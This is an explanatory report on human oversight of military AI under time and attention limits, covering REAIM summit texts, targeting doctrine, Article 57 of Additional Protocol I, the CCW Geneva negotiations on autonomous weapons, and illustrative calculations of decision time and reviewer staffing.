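# Human oversight of military AI under limits of time and attention

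## The principle and the terms it uses

In February 2023, governments met in The Hague for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and agreed a Call to Action, 25 short paragraphs on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. In paragraph 12, they stressed the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems". In the same sentence, they acknowledged that people may not always manage this oversight, adding the words "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".

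The Call defines none of these words, so their meaning has to come from ordinary and military usage. Safeguards are arrangements made in advance to prevent or contain harm, such as testing before a system enters service, a list of places it may not strike, a limit on how long it operates, and a means of switching it off. Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs and being able to correct, refuse or stop them. The limit of time is the interval between a system's output and the deadline for a decision on it, which may be days for a bridge and seconds for an incoming missile. Capacities are harder to define. The word plausibly covers both what one person can notice, remember and understand, and how much work a whole staff can handle with the people it has. Paragraph 13 supports the first reading, because in it the governments ask that personnel understand the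 systems they use and train in how to interact with them and rely on them.

"Bearing in mind" is also ambiguous. A designer could read it as an instruction to build oversight that a tired officer can perform in forty seconds, while a commander short of staff could read it as accepting that oversight will sometimes be limited. Nothing in the Call settles which reading is correct. Paragraph 8 is little help, because the governments warn there that slow adoption of AI may bring military disadvantage and that premature adoption may cause harm.

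### The wording at three summits, and who endorsed it

The Netherlands hosted the 2023 summit with South Korea as co-host, and about 2,000 delegates attended (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The resulting Call is not legally binding, a weakness that human rights experts and academics pointed out immediately. Reuters, in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, reported that more than 60 countries endorsed it. Just Security, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Both the United States and China therefore endorsed the sentence about human limits.

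The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and produced a Blueprint for Action. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) lists safeguards and the human role as separate items. Safeguards are now meant to make systems reliable and "reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences". The item on people calls for "appropriate human involvement", with measures related to "human judgement and control over the use of force". This is firmer than the Hague wording in one respect, because it mentions both control and force. But it omits the Hague clause on time and capacities and puts nothing in its place. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), reported 61 supporting states. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, reported that the United States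 was among them and that China, which had endorsed the earlier text, was not.

Part of the lost clause came back at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Under paragraph 12 of the REAIM Pathways to Action, software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How far a person should be involved depends on the operational context, the function, the system's technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and "human factors such as training and fatigue". Fatigue is a limit of capacity, and a more concrete one than anything in the 2023 text. The paragraph does not mention time, unless "operational context" is read to include it.

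Fewer states stood behind this document, which is also non-binding. Dawn, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), carried a Reuters report that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Three weeks later RSIS, in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, counted 40. The list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45. Britain, France and Ukraine are on it; the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not. (The report in Dawn also places China outside both earlier texts. For 2023 that contradicts RSIS, Lee and Reuters' own coverage at the time.)

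The drop in the number of signatories is weak evidence that governments have become less supportive of human oversight itself. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing policies that were more concrete than before, even though they were not legally binding.

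### From detecting a target to assessing the strike

The time a person has to make a judgement depends on the stage of the attack. US doctrine, as the Joint Targeting School teaches it, divides targeting into a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, the development and ranking of targets, the analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. For a target that planners know in advance, such as a depot, the cycle can take days or weeks and gives people several chances to object. A target nomination is a proposal, made during the cycle by an analyst or a piece of software, that forces attack a particular person or object.

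Targets that turn up at short notice go through a compressed sequence within the execution phase. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) call this dynamic targeting. Its six steps are known colloquially as the "kill chain", according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial guide to the doctrine from The Lightning Press.

| Step | What happens | What a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or an analyst detects something that could be a target | Where to look, and which detections deserve attention |
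| Fix | Analysts or software establish its position and identity | Whether the identification is good enough |
| Track | Sensors follow it | Whether it is still the same object, and who has come near it |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check restrictions | Whether to approve the attack |
| Engage | Forces use the weapon | Whether to fire, wait or call off the strike |
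| Assess | Staff examine the effects | Whether to strike again, and what to correct |

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. A single approval may cover one engagement or many.

Much of what matters happens before the "target" step, where most people would place the human decision. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy holds that forces acquire positive identification during the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. If software does the finding and fixing, the officer who approves the attack sees a completed identification and would have to re-examine it to catch a mistake. The officer's screen also does not show civilians whom the sensors missed.

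### Weapons that select targets, and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention in those tasks. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), signals from the surroundings trigger the strike when they match a general target profile, so the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Such weapons are older than the current interest in AI. The Phalanx, a gun for the close defence of ships that searches for and detects threats by itself, entered service in 1980 (Sari, 2026). Sari thinks machine learning will probably change the range of targets and surroundings for which armed forces use this kind of autonomy.

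A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Ukraine's defence ministry has announced AI tools that predict enemy drone attacks and help plan artillery operations (Outlook India, 2026). The ICRC lists both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons among the military applications of AI that pose significant risks. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares them by how much of the targeting cycle each covers and by its role in carrying out decisions. For oversight, they differ mostly in when the person judges. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a judgement before activation about a type of target in an area over a period, whereas the user of a decision-support system is supposed to judge each recommendation as it arrives.

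The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe the person's position. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, while a person on the loop can stop a system that otherwise proceeds without approval. Ukraine's new interceptor drones, for example, have an operator in the loop. According to the defence ministry, the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target. When a Phalanx is in automatic mode, the sailor at the console is on the loop and can order it to hold fire. If the drone operator is too slow, nobody fires and the attacking drone may get through, whereas if the sailor is too slow, the gun fires at whatever it has locked on to.

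Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the system's design, how it is deployed and whether the operator can step in before the engagement. Whatever the category, the legal duties fall on people. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC holds that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine its lawfulness themselves, because a machine cannot comply with the law on their behalf. It also accepts that decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm if they are properly designed and used. A commander may lawfully take advice from software but must still reach a judgement.

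### The human limits

Reaction time is the delay between a signal and a person's response. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a single button when an expected light comes on. Identifying a radar track and then choosing among several responses takes much longer, and considering who else might be near the target takes longer still. Working memory is the information a person can hold and use at once, which for most people is a handful of items. An officer comparing a target's position, the age of the photograph, the distance to a school and the rules in force has probably filled it. Sustained attention is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. It tends to fade over a long shift, which makes people poor supervisors of a machine that is nearly always right.

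Workload is the mental effort that a person's tasks demand at a given moment. People tend to skip checks when it is too high, and their minds wander when it is too low. Fatigue comes from lost sleep or long exertion, and it slows reactions and weakens memory and attention. A staff's review capacity is the most nominations or alerts it can examine properly in a given time. Adding trained officers increases this capacity, while software that generates nominations faster only lengthens the queue.

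Besides having limited time and effort, people misjudge how much to trust a machine. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than one's own judgement. Training officers to avoid one error may make them more prone to the other. Experiments are needed to establish how often each occurs and under what conditions.

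### Oversight and control

Regulators and diplomats often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their account, control is operational, and people apply it before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid more. Oversight can prevent harm only if people also have some control, because detecting a failure does not stop it.

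On this scheme, an officer who must approve each strike exercises control, and a lawyer who studies the strike log the following week exercises oversight. In the broader military and diplomatic usage, human oversight includes monitoring, judgement and the power to intervene. Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action makes little sense without this broader meaning, since a shortage of time is hardly a problem for someone reviewing strikes a week later. In this usage, control is the means by which a person's decision determines what the system does, such as its settings, boundaries, communication links and stop command. States negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva combine judgement and the means of control in one phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

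Watching a system is different from controlling it. A weapon that can fire only over an empty stretch of sea, for one hour, is under a good deal of control even if nobody is watching it. An analyst who watches a drone's video but has no link to call the drone back has no control over it.

Manheim and Homewood give a civilian example of control without human supervision. Fuel-injector pumps run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set their limits in advance. This works because engineers can specify the relevant situations beforehand, which is rarely possible on a battlefield. When the context changes or nothing bounds what the system may do, preset limits are not enough, and a person has to keep exercising judgment.

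Yet the person who still makes the judgments may be a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs in which a human approves what a computer has already determined, which lends "a veneer of human oversight" to an essentially automated process. But they think a person in the loop can control a system effectively, provided its builders design for this and can make a substantive case that it works. The person must also understand the system well enough to notice when it has failed.

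Suppose an officer has half a minute to review each nomination in a queue. The screen shows a position, a photograph and a score. The officer does not know what data produced the score, and has approved the last fifty nominations without hearing of any mistake. This officer is in the loop and has both the authority to refuse and a button for doing so, but has no grounds for refusing the fifty-first. "In the loop" applies equally to this officer and to a colleague with an hour to spend and a second source to check, so the term does not establish that a person who is present and formally in charge is able to judge.

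## What international and national rules require

An officer with half a minute for each target nomination has a legal duty to check it. How thorough the check must be depends largely on the meaning of "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. National policies and diplomatic texts on military AI cover the roles of people and machines in more detail than the treaty does, but none is binding international law.

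### What "feasible" demands of a commander

Article 57 opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so that they avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after approval, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

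States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The time available is one of those circumstances. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of talks in Geneva, the US delegate says that attacking with an autonomous weapon always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Feasibility affects how thorough these have to be, and the delegate gives the example of "how much time you have to conduct the assessment".

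A rushed check can be lawful. If a missile will hit a ship in twenty seconds, the crew can only do what is possible in that time. But often the attacker's own side creates the hurry. Suppose software nominates 200 buildings in a morning and the commander wants a decision on all of them by evening. If the buildings will still be there next week, it is practically possible to take longer over the check, shorten the list or add a second team of reviewers. The commander may have good military reasons for the timetable, and the usual definition of "feasible" allows for those. But a commander who chose the timetable can hardly cite it as the reason nobody could check properly.

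A target that is about to disappear is a harder case, because waiting for a second source may mean missing the chance to stop a rocket launcher from firing on a town. There can therefore be a humanitarian argument for haste too. But a lack of time is not evidence that a target is military. Under Articles 50 and 52 of the Protocol, when in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or a school is not in military use. If real doubt remains after the feasible check, they must delay the attack or call it off. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers these duties, and the Protocol sets no minimum time or number of sources.

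Article 57 implicitly requires a commander to slow down in some cases. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a UN war crimes prosecutor gave some support to a broad reading of the article. It called the obligation to do everything feasible high but not absolute, and it expected commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. If that is right, the duty also covers how a commander organises the staff, and somebody has to justify the choice to allow only half a minute per nomination.

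The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. But the ICRC regards its main rules on precautions as customary law, which binds every state, and the US delegation describes the rules on attack as binding on the United States. The disagreements are mostly about details, but those details matter a good deal in determining how long an officer must look at a screen.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of weapons, as SIPRI notes. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could ask whether an ordinary crew can verify targets at the pace the weapon sets, and refuse approval if they can't. But states choose their own method of review and don't have to publish the results, so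 outsiders seldom learn whether reviewers considered this. It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". A government that thinks it isn't can buy the software without an Article 36 review.

### National policies and the terms of suppliers

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US defence department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person in the loop. A commander who understands a weapon and decides to switch it on for an hour in a particular area may have exercised the appropriate level of judgment. The department leaves "appropriate" flexible because the right level varies with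 the weapon and the situation.

Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they fire at equipment and not at people.

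The second exemption is directly relevant to the Hague clause about time and capacities. In a time-critical attack there is too little time for a person to decide, and in a saturation attack there are too many threats for the crew to handle. The department responds to both limits by relaxing its approval procedure for the machine. This is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles over the sea, because the alternative is to lose the ship and few civilians are nearby. The reasoning would be much weaker for a weapon that attacks vehicles on a road, which the exemption does not cover.

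The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding US initiative from 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks leave out. The endorsing states agree to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This training is useful, but an officer who understands automation bias still needs time and a second source to catch a wrong target nomination, and the Declaration does not commit states to providing either.

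The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain's delegation in Geneva has put more weight on human judgement than on direct manual control. It argued in September 2026 that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of control, which also includes limits on the weapon and on where forces use it. On this view, a person judges the expected effects, as Article 57 requires, and the measures of control then put that judgement into practice.

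At the same meeting, China's delegate wanted human control at the core of the text and treated judgement as a part of control, which sounds stricter. But the delegate also objected to listing duration and geographical scope among the limits on a weapon, objected to a clause against changing a weapon's mission parameters without a human, and wanted deactivation mechanisms only "as needed". In 2022 China had proposed to treat autonomous weapons as unacceptable if they combined five characteristics, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they kill indiscriminately, but few armed forces would want a weapon like that anyway.

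The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Their statement covers the final decision but leaves open how much software may shape the warnings and advice that reach a president. The United States had gone further in February 2023, when the first version of the Political Declaration included human involvement in actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, but it dropped that passage from the version that other states endorsed. The two governments reached a further understanding on human involvement in November 2026 but have published no details, so outsiders cannot judge which decisions it covers or what the human involved would have to do.

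Companies can also set limits on how their AI is used. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, an opinion piece, points to the disagreement between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department over the limits of autonomous systems in war. Any terms that settle such a dispute bind the parties as a contract does. A supplier can refuse a use that the law allows, but only for its own product, and a department that dislikes the terms can renegotiate them or buy from another supplier. The officer's duties under IHL are the same whichever company's model proposed the target.

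### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The most detailed international text on human control comes from the CCW, whose 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying what kind of instrument it would be. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept the emerging wording in a running draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December, with provisional agreement on all of it and final agreement on none. (GGE stands for the group, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

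The central idea, in paragraph III.6, is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and IHL in particular. Paragraph III.7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure this. A human should assess the legal obligations. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the target types, duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, and there should be a way to deactivate it in time.

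Later provisions of the draft partly address human limitations. States should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" (IV.6) and provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do (V.3). The draft has no provision on how long a person needs to make a judgement, or on how many weapons or alerts one person can supervise.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the opening of part IV, under which states should take the measures there "in addition to their legal obligations". The first measure is the legal review of weapons, which many states already have to carry out under Article 36. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, made the same objection. If the phrase stayed in, a government could read everything in part IV as optional, including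 the clause on automation bias.

The draft applies only to autonomous weapons, not to decision-support systems. Even a strong final instrument would therefore not help an officer reviewing a queue of target nominations from such a system.

Whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript of the last formal session before adoption, the chair explained that neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's primary function matters. A drone that could select its own targets is covered even if its makers meant it mainly for something else. There is an exception when the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. The text still applies if they have only named a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which objects to attack.

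### Whether a person must be able to intervene

In the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the hardest argument was about what happens after someone activates the weapon. Ireland proposed that a person must retain "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation.

Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, threats arrive in seconds and a human would probably not have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully". The delegate added that demanding constant human control would contradict the notion of autonomy. Finland raised a different problem, that every weapon has a point of no return after which no human can call off the attack. It thought, however, that an autonomous weapon's software might still be able to abort the attack after that point.

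Norway answered that the Irish wording does not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. The chair's alternative would let humans exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL. Norway was concerned that this suggested a judgement before activation would always be enough. It often is enough, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 calls for a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate made the similar point that a commander may act with great care before launch and have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

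Norway's reading handles Singapore's example fairly well. When a ship's crew activates a defensive gun against incoming missiles, little is likely to change in the next few seconds, so the judgement made before activation can cover that time. The reading is harder to apply to a weapon that searches a district for six hours, since a bus may arrive in the third hour. If nobody can reassess the situation by then, one possible conclusion is that reassessment wasn't feasible and the attack was lawful. The other is that forces should not have sent that weapon to that district for six hours.

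The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It proposed that states first rule out the weapons that are hardest to control and then restrict the others. It wanted to limit these to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a house that fighters are using one day may be an ordinary house again the next.

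The United States proposed its own measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible". It argued that intervention is sometimes not feasible and that IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. Israel went further and objected to any wording that might require a human determination for each use, arguing that states can also exercise judgement beforehand, through design and mission planning. Sri Lanka's delegate, by contrast, called the word "indirect" a legal loophole and warned that armed forces could easily invoke operational context to lower the threshold for control.

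States disagreed even about the order of the words. The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because it thought the old order encouraged people to infer some form of ongoing human control. Pakistan objected that once "human" no longer applied to both nouns, a reader could suppose that a machine might control itself. Belgium pointed out that the old phrase was already a compromise for states that had originally wanted "meaningful human control".

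### What the adopted report kept

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. The chair had stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting finished in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. A week later, the chair described the result at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares the December clauses with participants' reports of the last week and the outcome.

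| December 2025 clause | What it asked for | What participants reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| III.6 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The requirement stayed, as "control and human judgment" |
| III.7.A | A responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations, regard for ethics | The chair put the human assessment in a separate clause on 3 September; Human Rights Watch found the reference to ethics gone from the final text |
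| III.7.B | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair proposed dropping the number of engagements; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back |
| III.7.C | No significant change to the mission without a human | Türkiye recorded its own reading of this clause just before adoption |
| III.7.D | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | The United States and China asked for looser wording |
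| III.7.E | A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The ICRC asked for a restriction to objects that are military by nature |
| III.8 | Regard for these rules in design, development and use | Human Rights Watch found the references to design and development gone |
| IV.6 | Measures against automation bias | Human Rights Watch does not list this among the deletions |
| V.3 | Understandable interfaces, guidance and training | The chair mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, without listing them |

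Leaving design and development out of the rules matters for oversight because engineers make choices, years before anyone uses a weapon, that determine whether an operator can understand its display or switch it off. If the human role begins only at the moment of use, a commander may be given a weapon that nobody could supervise well.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also reports that by 1 September the draft had provisions on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that these were gone by the end of the week. None of the four words is in the December draft, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, noted in January that earlier wording on predictability and reliability was missing. The report therefore lost less relative to the December draft than relative to the 1 September draft.

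Accounts differ on which law the human role is meant to uphold. Human Rights Watch says the wording was narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is broader than that. The United States had proposed it during the week, and Norway took it to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. On either account, the wording is narrower than in December.

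The chair had explained other changes on 3 September, when he circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed a paragraph that used the word "shall" because some delegations thought it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. The draft had also asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. The chair changed this so that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. His reason is valid, but the difference is large for an operator under pressure. A manual that an expert could follow in an afternoon would meet the new wording even if the operator on duty had not understood it.

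Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, has claimed that states weakened a duty of human review. He is right about the direction of the changes. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, also describes Washington seeking flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and a campaigner complaining that states diluted the text in the last hours. But "duty" is too strong a word for the earlier text, because the December draft never required a person to review each target. The closest provision, in III.7.A, was that states "should" ensure a human assessment of legal obligations, and that draft was only provisional. The chair's draft of 3 September still contained that assessment, and his later summary includes control and human judgement as a requirement.

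### Where limits of time and capacity appear

Among these texts, the Hague Call to Action is unusual in stating that oversight must take people's limited time and capacities into account. The others leave these limits implicit or mention them for a different purpose.

| Text | Status | Limits of time | Limits of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binding on its parties | Implied by "feasible" | Implied by "feasible" |
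| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | National policy | "Time-critical" attacks, as a ground for exemption | "Saturation" attacks, as a ground for exemption |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | None | Automation bias and training |
| CCW draft (December 2025) | Provisional | Implied by "context-appropriate" | Automation bias, training and interfaces |

Diplomats know that time and attention are limited, and they use this in their arguments. Singapore cited a crew's cognitive capacity as a reason not to require the ability to intervene, and the United States cited short time as a reason some assessments will be less thorough than others. Both are probably right about the facts, but the same facts could support a ban on using a weapon where nobody has time to make the judgements the law requires. No government has yet got such a ban into an agreed text. The closest candidates are the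 limits on targets, area and duration, which reduce how much a person has to judge.

Rules address automation bias more fully than the time available for review, perhaps because a government can promise training without slowing operations. Committing to a minimum review time or a maximum number of nominations per officer would slow operations, and an opponent might not make the same commitment.

### The two-year mandate of November 2026

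The experts' report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years and met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a mandate to finish a new protocol within one year, in its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States wanted to take five years and end with non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

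The conference extended the talks by two years and left the legal form of any agreement open. A News reported that a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, noted that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and insisted that the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

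There is a majority for a treaty, though its size depends on what states are asked. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. By November about 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters.

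Support is wider still in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up two days of talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against and 15 abstaining (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In 2025, 156 supported a call to complete the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee called for the negotiation of an instrument. The three resolutions asked for different things, so the small differences in the numbers mean little. None of them could compel the CCW to act, because a single objection can block a decision there.

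The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. The ICRC (2026) considered the draft that went into the final week a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Human Rights Watch asks for much the same prohibitions. It also wants references to human rights law, which would matter if police forces acquired such weapons. It considers even the weakened report enough to start from.

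Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law, but that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The United States opposes a binding treaty and wants many of the measures worded to require only what is feasible.

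Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after recording its reservations. It interprets "control and human judgment" as setting no standard beyond existing IHL and requiring no constant direct control, and "must" as binding each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia and the United States also oppose one, so a binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless some governments change their minds.

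States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines after becoming frustrated with the consensus rule. The United States never ratified that convention, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. It is doubtful that autonomous weapons would follow the same course, since the major military powers are investing in them and expect much from them.

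## How time and numbers limit human review

The legal and diplomatic texts leave open how long a check on a target can take and how many checks one officer can do in a shift. Arithmetic can narrow both questions. It can show that a staff had too little time to examine all its nominations properly, but not that a staff with enough time used it well. The calculations below mostly use round, invented numbers, marked as illustrations. Anyone with real figures from a ship or headquarters can substitute them.

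### The seconds before a missile arrives

Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 30 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds. The ship needs 20 seconds to establish a track, which is a steady estimate of the missile's position, speed and course. The interceptor needs another 30 seconds to reach the missile.

decision time = distance ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

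= 30,000 ÷ 300 − 20 − 30 = 50 seconds

Fifty seconds is an upper limit. A crew that uses all of it fires when the missile is 9 km away, with little or no time for a second shot if the first one misses. The calculation is also rough, because a late launch shortens the interceptor's flight. If the missile flew at 900 metres per second, it would arrive in 33 seconds, which is less than tracking and the interceptor's flight take together. The crew would then have no time to decide after detection and would depend on a decision they had made earlier.

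In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a ship's radar detects a missile 56 km away, and the defending system needs 10 seconds to react. If the missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound, they meet about 26 km from the ship. If the missile flies three times as fast, they meet at about 11 km. If only the interceptor flies three times as fast, they meet at 39 km. With the faster interceptor, a crew willing to hit the slower missile at 26 km could wait about 50 seconds longer before firing, which gives them more time for judgement.

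Attackers try to shorten the time available for human review by using faster missiles and flying them low, so that the curve of the earth hides them from radar for longer. Mounting a ship's radar higher gives limited help, because the radar must be four times as high to see a low missile at twice the distance.

The US Navy training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it at less than a minute. Crews in the Red Sea had similarly little time in early 2024, when the Houthi militia in Yemen was firing ballistic missiles at shipping. In a CBS broadcast transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason said his crew could see such a missile when it was one to two minutes away, and that he himself had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

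In that time a captain can confirm that the track behaves like a missile and say yes or no, but he can't ask for a second source. But the crews sometimes had an earlier warning. Rear Admiral Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said in the same broadcast that attacks had often come five or ten minutes after a Houthi reconnaissance drone appeared. A crew that starts checking when it sees the drone has minutes to establish which nearby aircraft and ships are civilian before an attack.

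### How many reviewers a queue needs

When software nominates targets, the difficulty for reviewers is usually the number of nominations. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review of AI output in fields such as patents and litigation, states the basic constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. To work out how many reviewers are needed, a planner must also set utilisation, the share of a shift that each reviewer spends reviewing.

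reviewers on duty = arrivals per hour × hours per review ÷ planned utilisation

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 nominations a day and spend 10 minutes on each. About 42 nominations arrive every hour, requiring 6.9 hours of work. If each reviewer is busy 70% of the time, this takes 9.9 reviewers, so ten must be on duty at once, or thirty over three shifts, plus cover for illness and leave. The 70% figure has some basis in research. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

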